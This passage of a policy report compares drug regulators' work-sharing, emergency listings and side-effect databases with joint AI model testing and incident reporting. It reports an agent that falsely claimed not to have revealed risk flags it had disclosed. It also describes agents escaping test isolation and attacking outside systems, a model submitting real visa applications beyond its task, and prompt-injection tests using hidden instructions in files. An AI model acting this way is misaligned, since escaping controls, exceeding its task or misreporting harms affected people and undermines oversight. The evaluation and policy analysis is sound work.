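Other delays have more ordinary causes. Companies sometimes skip the smaller markets or send different dossiers to different countries, which raises the problem of sameness again. Some regulators cannot get the joint report after the meeting, which could be fixed without a new treaty. One official told Ngum and colleagues that the countries received only a list of approved products, although they needed the report to register them.

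The African Medicines Agency is supposed to bring more of this work together across the continent. Its treaty took effect in November 2021, its headquarters are in Kigali, and in June 2025 it got its first director-general, Delese Mimi Darko, who had run Ghana's regulator. The treaty lets the agency assess selected products and coordinate inspections, but the agency is not meant to replace national regulators, so even at full strength it would not by itself spare a company the national applications. In late 2026 it is probably still too new to take over most of the regional schemes' work.

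### The network's joint exercises

AI institutes have also tried testing together. The evaluation network published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later ones as of October 2026.

The first joint test was a small pilot, which the network presented in San Francisco. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three sets of questions. The American institute ran one set in 14 languages and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The report mentions input from other members but does not say who contributed what.

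For the exercise presented in Paris in February 2025, Singapore and Japan led tests of safeguards in ten languages, and Britain led a separate strand on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language tests. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and native speakers marked the answers. On average, 85 percent of one model's answers were acceptable and 74 percent of the other's. Results in other languages were usually somewhat worse than in English, although English did worse on privacy. Jailbreaking was the weakest area.

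The marking showed why a shared test still needs local judgement. One prompt treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright, but the Canadian team pointed out that its copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A model that helped a Canadian copy the poem would have failed the test for assisting with something legal. The institutes also used another language model to mark the answers, and it disagreed with the human markers on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones.

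The largest exercise tested agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. The network published the results at its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fraud and leakage tests used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. In others the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send away the user's money or data, like the doctored letters that worry the tax ministry. The larger model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent. These rates are low partly because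 an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not complete it.

An agent could also look safe because it was incompetent. The smaller model did 8 percentage points better on leakage in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team, which studied the Farsi results, thought the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. A ministry that read only the pass rates could conclude that the model was safer in Farsi.

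For the hacking tests, the British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 tasks, usually ten times each. Raising the models' limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) made almost no difference. Faulty tasks sometimes mattered more. One prompt called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and that error alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

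The analysis also found that Model E did worse at higher temperature settings, which make output more random. The report's summary of key findings attributes the decline to Model F instead. An institute that read only the summary would adjust the wrong model, which is a good reason to give relying authorities the full report, as the WHO's procedures do.

### The same tasks in Singapore and Korea

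The best evidence on whether two institutes get the same result comes from a smaller project by the Singaporean and South Korean institutes, described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). The institutes wrote 12 office and customer-service tasks, six each. In one, an agent had to send another company a summary of a meeting without revealing that its own employer was considering suing that company. Both institutes ran all 12 tasks ten times on each of the same three models. They used the same marking criteria, but each built its own testing software.

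The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent met every safety criterion or every correctness criterion.

| Tasks and model | Safe, Singapore's runs | Safe, Korea's runs | Correct, Singapore's runs | Correct, Korea's runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Singapore's tasks, Model A | 52 | 57 | 38 | 42 |
| Singapore's tasks, Model B | 100 | 98 | 58 | 35 |
| Singapore's tasks, Model C | 55 | 47 | 50 | 43 |
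| Korea's tasks, Model A | 46 | 40 | 71 | 70 |
| Korea's tasks, Model B | 60 | 53 | 75 | 67 |
| Korea's tasks, Model C | 37 | 38 | 65 | 50 |

The safety figures differ by at most 8 points, which could easily be chance with about 60 runs per figure. The correctness figures differ by as much as 23 points. If the ministry had received only Singapore's report, it would have reached much the same conclusion about how often these agents leak data, but perhaps formed too high an opinion of how well Model B does its work.

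The agreement on safety is less reassuring because both institutes used the same language model as the judge, and any problem it tended to miss would affect both sets of results. The institutes' results also differed more on some individual tasks than in the totals. On a task about a delayed delivery, Model A met 43 percent of the safety criteria in Singapore's runs and 58 percent in Korea's.

In the transcripts, an agent handling a refund noted that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags, then listed them in its message to the customer. Afterwards it reported that it had not revealed them.

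### Who ran the models

The institutes that led the network's exercises also ran the models and built the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published record of each member's role and found no sign that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya's role did grow, as it marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers in the multilingual exercise and wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, though Singapore ran those tasks. The automatic judges' ratings differed from human ratings most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

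Adan and colleagues see this as a lack of control, which may be right for Kenya but is harder to show for Canada. They acknowledge that the reports may leave out some of the partners' work and that a country may have chosen its role. The East African medicines scheme divides work in a similar way, giving complex dossiers to the stronger regulators and companies' replies to the weaker ones. But South Sudan can still refuse a drug that Tanzania reviewed. Kenya had no such decision to make after the AI exercises, so its influence depended entirely on its part in the testing.

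Canada and Britain may soon work together more closely on AI testing. They renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026, two days after the report that the US government had again allowed British testers early access to American models. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges on testing methods and the capabilities of frontier models. Sensitive reports will go through the intelligence channels that the two countries share with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The agreement says only that they will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. It also mentions standards that would allow "recognition" of AI security practices, but does not promise that the two countries will recognise each other's test results.

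### What separates the exercises from a joint drug review

The exercises seem closest to Access in how they divided the work, but what happened afterwards was very different. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, states that the main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. The agent report labels its models A to F, and the multilingual report does not say which results belong to Mistral Large and which to Gemma 2. A ministry could not approve or refuse a model on that basis, just as a regulator could not authorise a drug from a report that left out the drug's name.

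This was a reasonable choice for early work, because developers and governments are likely to be more comfortable with an experiment than with a verdict, and the institutes were still finding mistakes in their tasks. But it also means the exercises have not tested the harder part of work-sharing, in which partners must agree on what a result means while a company waits for an answer and a minister wants to know whether to buy.

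Four of the five Access members (Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Kingdom) also belong to the evaluation network. Their drug regulators already know how to divide the review of a dossier and combine their questions, and their AI institutes could learn from them with little effort.

### Dividing one model among four institutes

The following example is an extrapolation, because no published plan seems to divide the evaluation of a frontier model among mid-sized states in this way. If Australia, Canada, Singapore and South Korea wanted to know whether their ministries should use a new model, they could divide the tests among themselves. Australia could test the model's hacking ability, and Singapore could test for data leaks and fraud. Canada, which has a high-security laboratory for dangerous pathogens, could test for biological weapons risks. South Korea could examine whether the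 model hides mistakes or exceeds its instructions.

If each area took ten weeks of staff time, an institute working alone would need 40 weeks to cover all four. In the group, it would spend ten weeks on its own area, two on rerunning a fifth of a partner's tasks, and perhaps four on meetings and the joint report, for a total of 16. The reruns should use different software and a different judge model, and the institute doing them should choose the tasks before it sees its partner's results.

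If the four institutes divide testing by risk area, they could miss failures that span two areas. For example, a hidden instruction in an email might make an agent find a password and use it to enter another network. Singapore might stop its test when the password leaked, while Australia might start its own by giving the agent a password, so neither would test the whole sequence. Drug assessors face the same difficulty when an impurity described in the manufacturing data explains a side effect in the trials. The institutes would therefore need to review some of their logs together and set aside time for unplanned tests.

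The speed of joint testing would depend on preparation. Translating and checking the tasks for the agent exercise was a large job, but institutes can do such work before they receive a model. They could then aim to spend two weeks testing it and another two putting questions to the developer and writing the report.

All four institutes would need direct access to the same fixed version of the model, with the same settings, for the whole month. Adan and colleagues recommend that every partner in a joint exercise get direct access, written terms and the right to publish separately. A developer might accept this more readily from a group, because it would negotiate once and answer one list of questions. But if the developer refused, by its own choice or at its government's request, all four institutes would lose access together. They should agree beforehand which tests they could still run on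 the public version.

Each institute should keep the most dangerous details of its tests to itself, so Canada would tell the others how often the model gave useful help with a pathogen but would not share the model's answers.

Containment is harder to divide between institutes. *AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026 through a flaw in the service that installed its software packages. If four institutes used identical software, they would all have the same flaw. Separate systems would reduce that risk and make the reruns more informative, but would cost more to build. Each institute should have someone on duty who can stop its runs, and should be required to warn the other three immediately if an agent escapes.

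The joint report would name the model and version, give the results for each area and record any disagreement. Each government would then decide for itself which uses to allow. Singapore might let the model answer customers' emails, while Canada might only let it draft replies for staff to check.

The tax ministry's country could join such a group without its own institute. It could contribute letters in its two languages, with and without hidden instructions, as Kenya contributed fraud tasks. It should ask to run the tests on these letters itself, since its technicians already know how to give letters to a model and would be the first to notice if a translation had made the test invalid.

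## Reliance in an emergency

Even with good preparation, the four institutes would need about a month to test a model together, and some decisions cannot wait that long. Regulators faced this problem during the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016, when no licensed vaccine existed. The WHO set up a procedure for assessing unlicensed products, but it achieved little at first. The WHO received two applications for Ebola vaccines and listed neither, and listed only three of the 33 Zika tests submitted. After a consultation in 2017, it replaced the procedure with Emergency Use Listing, which was first tested on a large scale during COVID-19.

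### What a listing requires

WHO's *Emergency Use Listing Procedure* (2022) sets out the current rules. A product normally qualifies only if it is for a serious disease that could cause an outbreak and that existing products have failed to control. The manufacturer must already have the remaining trials under way and must promise to apply later for prequalification, which accepts only licensed products. WHO insists that a listing is no substitute for prequalification, because it rests on less evidence. People facing a deadly disease with no good treatment may reasonably accept more uncertainty about a product.

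For a vaccine, the WHO wants manufacturing data and clinical data on the dose, initial safety and the immune response. Evidence that the vaccine prevents disease is desirable but not essential. If there is none, the WHO can treat the immune response as a likely predictor of protection, as long as trials are running to check this. The label must state that the vaccine is for emergency use only, and the manufacturer needs a plan for telling recipients what is still uncertain.

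The WHO tries to do most of the work before an emergency begins. Experts carry out an initial review, which usually takes three months, or one month if the emergency has already started. They update the review as trial data arrive, and an advisory group can then usually make a recommendation within five working days. If a trusted regulator has already authorised the product for emergency use, the WHO can often start from that regulator's report.

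A listing generally lasts 12 months. The WHO can extend it, or end it early if new data change the balance of benefits and risks or the emergency is over. The manufacturer has to report changes to the product, collect safety data and meet commitments by agreed dates, as the WHO's *Post EUL Submissions Procedure* (2022) explains. The manufacturer also agrees at the start that the WHO may publish a negative result and share its reports with any interested member state, as long as trade secrets are protected. The manufacturer therefore doesn't need to sign a separate consent form for each country, as it does under the WHO's collaborative procedure. Each state still decides for itself whether to allow the product.

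### From the first listing to the first doses

The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine was the first COVID-19 vaccine on the WHO's list. American, European and British regulators had been reviewing its data since early October 2020, as the companies produced them. Britain authorised the vaccine on 1 December, the United States on the 11th and the EU on the 21st. The WHO, which had attended the EMA's meetings and received its reports, listed the vaccine on 31 December on the basis of the EU authorisation.

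*Regulatory agilities impacting review timelines for Pfizer/BioNTech's BNT162b2 mRNA COVID-19 vaccine* (Patel, Macdonald and colleagues, 2023), a study by Pfizer and BioNTech staff, examined 73 national and regional approvals of the vaccine. Regulators used reliance in 62 of them. The median review took 13 days, compared with 450 days for Pfizer's products in normal times. This comparison exaggerates the effect of reliance because regulators also waived other requirements and gave the vaccine priority. The median of 95.5 days in Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand is a better comparison, because these countries faced the same pandemic but probably did their own reviews.

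Nine countries in Africa and the Middle East approved the vaccine based on the WHO listing alone, without a national submission or review. That is closer to recognition than to reliance, and the WHO's decision depended on the EMA's. The risk was tolerable partly because the British and American regulators had reviewed the vaccine separately.

Supply to poorer countries also depended on the listing. COVAX, the international scheme for buying and sharing COVID-19 vaccines, could supply a vaccine only after the WHO had listed it, according to WHO (2021). In January 2021, COVAX expected nearly 150 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine by the end of March. The WHO listed versions made in South Korea and India on 15 February, after a review that DCVMN puts at under four weeks. The first doses left for Ghana nine days later.

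*Strengthening Vaccine Regulation* (Ostad Ali Dehaghi, Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues, 2025), a study led by WHO staff, reports that 101 of the 145 countries and territories that wanted the AstraZeneca vaccine through COVAX had cleared it within 15 days of the listing. Of those 101, 28 required only an import permit. Countries that accepted a WHO or foreign approval typically took one to five days, while those that used the WHO's or another regulator's assessment to make their own decision took five to 30. Richer countries and more mature regulators tended to be slower, mainly because they were assessing vaccines that nobody had reviewed before.

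Delivery could still be slow after a quick approval. Governments also had to agree to compensate people harmed by the vaccine, and lower-income countries had to submit a vaccination plan (Gavi, 2021, *The largest global rollout of vaccines in history just got one step closer*). Forty-two days after the first shipment, COVAX had delivered about 38 million doses to more than 100 economies. Gavi's *COVAX reaches over 100 economies 42 days after first international delivery* (2021) attributes the limited supply to manufacturers' production problems and rising demand in India.

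### Vaccines that only some countries accepted

Many countries did not wait for the WHO to list a vaccine before using it. Russia authorised Sputnik V in August 2020, before its large efficacy trial, and dozens of other countries later used it although the WHO never listed it. India authorised its own vaccine, Covaxin, ten months before the WHO listed it. Without a listing, a small regulator had much less independent evidence to read, though the lack of one did not prove that a vaccine was bad. A listing was not a permanent guarantee. In April 2022 the WHO suspended UN supplies of Covaxin after inspectors found manufacturing deficiencies.

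People who had received a listed vaccine could still have trouble travelling. The EU's COVID certificate, introduced in July 2021, required member states to accept vaccines authorised in the EU but let each state decide whether to accept others on the WHO's list. The Indian-made AstraZeneca vaccine, which COVAX had sent to Ghana, had no EU authorisation. WHO's *Joint COVAX Statement on the Equal Recognition of Vaccines* (2021) asked governments to accept every vaccine that the WHO or a stringent regulator had found safe and effective, and warned of a "two-tier system". The EMA had not assessed the Indian factory, which was a good reason not to sell its doses in Europe but a poor reason to treat travellers who had received them as unvaccinated.

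### Two pauses over blood clots

Reliance faced its hardest test when doctors in Europe reported blood clots in people who had received the AstraZeneca vaccine. By 10 March 2021 the EMA knew of 30 cases among about 5 million recipients, no more than it would have expected without the vaccine, according to *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*. By 16 March, 17 EU countries had still suspended the vaccine (*Information and vaccine hesitancy*). On 18 March the EMA concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most of the countries resumed using it after about a week.

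The Democratic Republic of the Congo had received 1.7 million doses from COVAX and planned to start vaccinating on 15 March, but it suspended the vaccine. The health minister said the government was waiting for the conclusions of European researchers and its own scientific committee (Pelz, 2021, *African countries temporarily suspend AstraZeneca vaccine*). Cameroon also stopped, while Ghana and Ethiopia followed the WHO's advice to continue. Congo began vaccinating about a month after the EMA's conclusion. By the end of April it was returning 1.3 million doses that it could not use before they expired in June (Jerving, 2021, *DRC to return 1.3M COVAX vaccine doses before expiry*). Public mistrust and poor transport may have slowed the campaign anyway, but the delay must have made things worse.

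The European concern was justified, because the vaccine turned out to cause a rare and dangerous kind of clot. On 7 April a WHO safety committee called the link plausible but unconfirmed, and Britain advised offering people under 30 another vaccine where possible (*COVID-19, Vaccines, and Thrombotic Events*). Britain could do this because it had other vaccines, but Congo had little else to offer, so it needed to make a different decision about the same risk.

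South Africa handled a similar warning better. On 13 April the United States paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six cases of a rare clotting disorder in 6.8 million doses. South Africa had given the vaccine to 289,787 health workers in a study and found no such cases, according to SAMRC's *Sisonke Phase 3 b study temporarily paused*. South Africa's regulator saw no major safety concern in the local data but still asked for a pause while it obtained more information from the manufacturer and the FDA (SAHPRA, 2021).

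The local figures offered little reassurance. At the American rate, South Africa should have expected about 0.26 cases, so there was a 77 percent chance of finding none even if the risk was the same. Vaccination resumed on 28 April. According to the Western Cape Government, SAHPRA required the study to tell participants about the risk and obtain their consent again, and recommended leaving out pregnant and breastfeeding women for the time being.

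### Mpox

The WHO declared an emergency over mpox on 14 August 2024. Europe and the United States had already licensed one vaccine, Jynneos, so the WHO could prequalify it instead of using an emergency listing. It did so on 13 September, after defending the pace of its review. ASCP's *WHO Authorizes First Mpox Vaccine For Use In Adults* (2024) summarises a *New York Times* report that the announcement surprised even the head of the vaccine's manufacturer. UNICEF had opened a tender two weeks earlier and by 26 September had a supply agreement covering 77 countries (UNICEF, 2024).

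In November the WHO gave an emergency listing to a Japanese vaccine, LC16m8, which opened the way to vaccinating children. Japan had already promised 3.05 million doses to Congo, according to CIDRAP's *WHO grants emergency listing for Japan’s LC16 mpox vaccine*. Congo had recorded more than 39,000 suspected cases that year. An earlier mpox emergency had ended in May 2023, which left more than a year to prepare both reviews. The listing procedure provides for such early work, but it saves time only if the manufacturer applies and the WHO begins its review before the next outbreak.

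### Letting a new model into critical services

No published proposal seems to apply Emergency Use Listing to AI models, so this comparison is an extrapolation. Suppose criminals are using a newly released model to find flaws in the software that runs a country's electricity grid. The grid company wants to use the same model to find the flaws first. A foreign institute has tested the model for two weeks and found that it is good at hacking, but has not finished testing its safeguards.

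This resembles an emergency authorisation because the threat is serious and already present, and waiting for a full evaluation would leave the grid exposed. The tax ministry could not make the same argument for a new model that only drafted better letters, because it could rely on the old model or its officers for another two months with little harm. If a government treated a developer's release date as an emergency, it would soon be declaring emergencies every few weeks.

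A good score on a hacking test is like an immune response to a vaccine. It suggests that the model will help, but the company would still need to test the model on its own software. It could give the model an older copy containing 40 flaws that its engineers have since fixed but never disclosed. If the model found 30 of them, it would probably be worth using. The company could run this trial in a few days, on machines with no connection to the internet or the live grid. After the British institute's incident in July, running it without that isolation would be reckless.

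The government could then allow the model to search for flaws while engineers checked and installed every repair. The institute would send further results as it got them, and the company could give the model more access if those results were good. Deployment is easier to reverse than vaccination because the company can switch the model off, although it cannot take back leaked information.

Twelve months would be too long for a temporary emergency permission, because suppliers release new versions so often. It could end after 60 days or when the supplier changes the model, whichever comes first. The supplier should also agree in advance to complete the missing tests and report any serious failure. Otherwise the permission could become permanent because nobody wants to remove a working system.

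### Restricting a model after a warning from abroad

A warning about a model already in use is closer to a safety recall. Waiting for better evidence prolongs the possible harm, but restricting the model quickly takes away a service people may need. Since alarming test results carry over to other settings more reliably than reassuring ones, a credible finding from a foreign institute can justify a short restriction even if that institute tested a slightly different version of the model.

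Suppose an institute reports that a new way of hiding instructions in scanned letters can make the tax ministry's model reveal other people's files. The ministry receives 5,000 letters a week. If ten letters a week used the trick and it worked one time in five, leaving the model's file search on during a two-week investigation would expose about four taxpayers' files. The ministry could instead turn off the search at once and have officers look up the files themselves. At three minutes a letter, that would take 250 hours a week, or about seven full-time staff. The ministry could probably manage this for two weeks, and the model could still draft replies.

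The answer might be different for an ambulance service that used a model to sort emergency calls and no longer had enough trained staff to sort them by hand. Stopping the model immediately could lead to deaths, much as Congo's pause left people without a vaccine. The service might keep the model running with a person checking the most urgent calls.

Like South Africa, the ministry should not be much reassured by having seen no incidents of its own. But unlike a vaccine regulator, it can have its technicians try the attack themselves. If the institute shares the method, they could send the model 300 doctored letters the same afternoon. If the institute considers the method too dangerous to share, it could run the test on the ministry's configuration and report the result.

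When another government suspends a model, the ministry should ask for the finding itself, because the suspension alone reveals little about the reason. Seventeen European suspensions in March 2021 were all based on much the same reports, so together they were weaker evidence than their number suggested. A foreign government might also restrict a model for trade or national security reasons that have no bearing on whether the model leaks tax files.

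Any restriction should come with a review date, perhaps seven days away, and a stated condition for ending it. Congo had neither a fixed date nor a clear test for resuming, and its doses were approaching expiry. The ministry also needs to decide in advance who can turn off the file search on a Sunday night and how quickly the supplier must respond. Patel and colleagues found that 52 of the 65 countries that gave the Pfizer vaccine an emergency or conditional approval had no procedure for doing so before the pandemic. Those countries improvised one, but they had months of warning. The ministry might have only a few hours, so it would help to practise once a year by turning off the file search for an afternoon and checking whether officers can still find the files.

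## Shared monitoring after approval

The ministry can turn off the file search quickly only if it learns of the danger, and the first failures may happen in another country. Medicines regulators pool their reports of suspected side effects for much the same reason. Around 1960, thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before doctors in different countries connected the cases. According to the St Vincent and the Grenadines Pharmacovigilance and Drug Information Centre, the World Health Assembly responded in 1963 by calling for faster sharing of information on side effects, and ten countries started the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring in 1968.

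Small countries gain the most from pooling reports. Suppose the blood-pressure tablet makes the throat swell dangerously in one patient in 10,000, and 20,000 Ghanaians take it. There should be about two cases in Ghana, and the regulator may hear of neither. If 20 million people take the tablet worldwide, there should be about 2,000 cases. Even if doctors report only one in twenty, the pooled database will receive about 100 reports.

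### From a clinic to Uppsala

A doctor in Kumasi who treats one of these patients fills in a form with the patient's age and sex, the medicines taken, the dates of the reaction and the outcome. The doctor only needs to suspect that the tablet caused the reaction. The form goes to the national centre, which in Ghana is part of the medicines regulator. Patients and drug companies can also report. The national centre reviews the report and sends it to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden, which adds it to the VigiBase database, as *Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients* explains.

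Reports from different countries are comparable because they share a format and two dictionaries (*A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*). WHODrug identifies the product, so reports about a Ghanaian and a Brazilian brand of the same drug are counted together. MedDRA, which the ICH developed, gives each reaction a standard term. It has five levels, from narrow descriptions to broad classes such as heart disorders, and includes ready-made searches for important topics (*Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases*).

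The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, an independent non-profit foundation with about 200 staff, runs the programme under an agreement between Sweden and the WHO. It says the programme now has over 180 member countries and regions. VigiBase held 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026). Coverage is very uneven. Excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines, 43.7 percent came from the Americas and 1.6 percent from the WHO's African region, which has about 15 percent of the world's people. A side effect seen mainly in people with malaria could therefore take longer to detect.

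A doctor and a manufacturer may both report the same patient's reaction. Panajotovikj and Mestres treated reports as duplicates if they agreed on the drug, reaction, date, age, sex and several other fields, allowing for one small difference. This removed about 7 percent of the reports in VigiBase and left 39.5 million. The UMC's screening had flagged only 2 percent of an earlier version, according to *Evaluation of cardiovascular toxicity of the atezolizumab and bevacizumab combination*. Loosening the matching rule leaves fewer patients counted twice but also deletes some reports that aren't duplicates.

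### How analysts find a signal

Nobody can read 42 million reports, so analysts look for drugs and reactions that appear together more often than they would by chance. The UMC measures this with the information component (IC):

IC = log2((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5))

"Observed" is the number of reports that mention both the drug and the reaction. The expected number is:

expected = reports on the drug × reports of the reaction / all reports

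Suppose a database contains 1,000,000 reports, of which 2,000 mention the blood-pressure tablet and 500 mention throat swelling. If the two were unrelated, we would expect about one report to mention both. If 12 do, the IC is log2(12.5/1.5), or about 3.1. Each whole point is a doubling, so 3.1 means a bit more than eight times the expected number, after adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts.

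The adjustment stops analysts from pursuing single reports. If the formula predicts 0.02 reports and one arrives, that is 50 times the expected number, but the IC is only 1.5. Analysts also calculate a 95 percent interval for the IC and normally look further only if its lower end is above zero. The lower end is about 2.1 for the 12 reports and about −2.3 for the single one.

Pooled data have revealed patterns that one hospital could hardly have seen. In 2018, Salem and colleagues used VigiBase to study immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. They found 18 reports linking these drugs to temporal arteritis, an inflammation of arteries in the head that can cause blindness. VigiBase then had about 16.3 million reports, including 31,321 on these drugs and 696 of temporal arteritis. The expected number of reports with both was therefore about 1.3,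 and the IC was about 3.3. Doctors had previously published only a few isolated cases.

A high IC is a reason to read the reports, but it does not prove that the drug caused the reaction. Temporal arteritis and cancer both mostly affect people over 50, so age alone would produce some of the excess. Reviewers check whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, faded when they stopped and came back when they restarted. They also look for a plausible mechanism and evidence from other studies. Each national regulator then decides whether to change the leaflet, ask the company for a study or do nothing.

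Under-reporting of side effects complicates shared monitoring. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that doctors and others typically failed to report about 94 percent of side effects. A summary published by Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, attributes under-reporting in hospitals to time pressure and complicated paperwork.

If people under-report everything equally, the IC changes fairly little. With half of all the reports in the example missing, the database would have 6 reports of throat swelling with the tablet against an expected 0.5, and the IC would still be 2.7. Uneven reporting distorts it more. If doctors thought this reaction too familiar to mention and sent only 3 of the 12 reports, the IC would fall to about 1.2, with the lower end of the interval below zero, and nobody would investigate the reaction. A newspaper story about the tablet could instead raise the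 IC.

Reports on other products also affect a medicine's IC. COVID-19 vaccines account for 13.9 percent of VigiBase, and Panajotovikj and Mestres excluded them when they looked for signals. If a vaccination campaign added 160,000 reports to the example, including 1,000 of throat swelling, the tablet's IC would drop from 3.1 to 2.0 even though the tablet had not changed.

The IC also doesn't measure how likely a patient is to have the reaction. Twelve reports might represent 12 cases or 200, and the database doesn't record how many people took the tablet safely.

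### Who has to report AI incidents

The best-known collections of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports. The AI Incident Database, in which editors catalogue harms involving AI, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Schwab and colleagues note that the OECD's monitor, which gathers news stories automatically, shows a sharper increase since January 2025. Both cover a wide range of incidents, from deepfakes to self-driving cars. The increases could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. At its recent pace, VigiBase receives about as many reports in an hour as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

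Some governments have begun to require reports from developers. These were the main rules in early December 2026:

| Rule | Status | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
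| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | In force from the beginning of 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours |
| US federal announcement of 9 October | Announced, with no stated penalty | Security incidents involving the developer's models | Immediately |

The thresholds for reporting AI incidents are much higher than those for medicines. EU law requires a drug company to report any suspected serious reaction to its product within 15 days. For the most part, California's AI law requires a report only after actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. It also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

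The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how much this leaves out. OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked the company in July, but Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did tell the EU AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that it is unclear whether the AI Act required a report. The Act's definition refers to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property. The European Commission says in non-binding guidance that the definition also includes cybersecurity breaches.

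The American federal duty to report AI incidents followed an incident involving an Anthropic model. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 visa applications in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, then announced that developers must report incidents and repair the harm. It called this a national security obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

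There is little sign that any law backs the announcement. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, though it put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of building a reporting system (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In mid-November Michael was still describing progress on national reporting standards (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). Fischer and Presta concluded at the end of that month that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. A developer that stayed silent would face no known fine, though it would risk angering the White House, whose goodwill it may need.

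The task force may also have softened its position. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force advised agencies in November to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports. This is a weak source because it is a news item from Emergent, a software company.

None of these rules seems to require a developer to tell a foreign government outside the EU that its model has entered that government's systems. When an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, OpenAI waited a month before telling the government, then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on carrying out California's law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. From 2027, California must publish an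 anonymised annual summary of the reports it receives. Foreign officials could read it, but the threshold for reporting is so high that the summary may contain little.

Shorter reporting deadlines would not solve the whole problem, because they are counted from when the developer discovers the incident. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed it in late September and the police learned of the incident in early October, so most of the delay came before the company knew there was anything to report.

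### What a pooled AI database would need

No counterpart to VigiBase seems to exist for frontier models. One based on the medicines model would collect reports from many countries to find patterns across them. The tax authority and other agencies would report to a national digital office, which would check the reports and forward them to an international host.

The participants would first have to agree on terms, and the Paris Declaration's signatories have recognised the value of aligning how they classify incidents. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defined a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. It left severity scores to future work. The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused through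 hidden instructions, so if a doctored letter made the tax ministry's model reveal another person's file, the leak would not count as a control incident, although it is the failure the ministry fears most.

A pooled database would need terms for both. It could copy MedDRA's levels, with "disclosure of personal data" as a broad class, "disclosure of another customer's record" below it, and "disclosure after a hidden instruction in a scanned document" below that. An office that did not know how a leak happened could still use the middle term.

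Each report would also need to identify the model, its version, and the instructions and tools around it. Many users know only the name of the product they bought, so the host could keep a dictionary, like WHODrug, that linked each product to the model inside it and recorded when the supplier changed that model. Identifying the model is harder when an agent attacks someone else's computers, because the victim may not know where the agent came from. For this reason, GovAI recommends requiring more reliable ways to trace agents.

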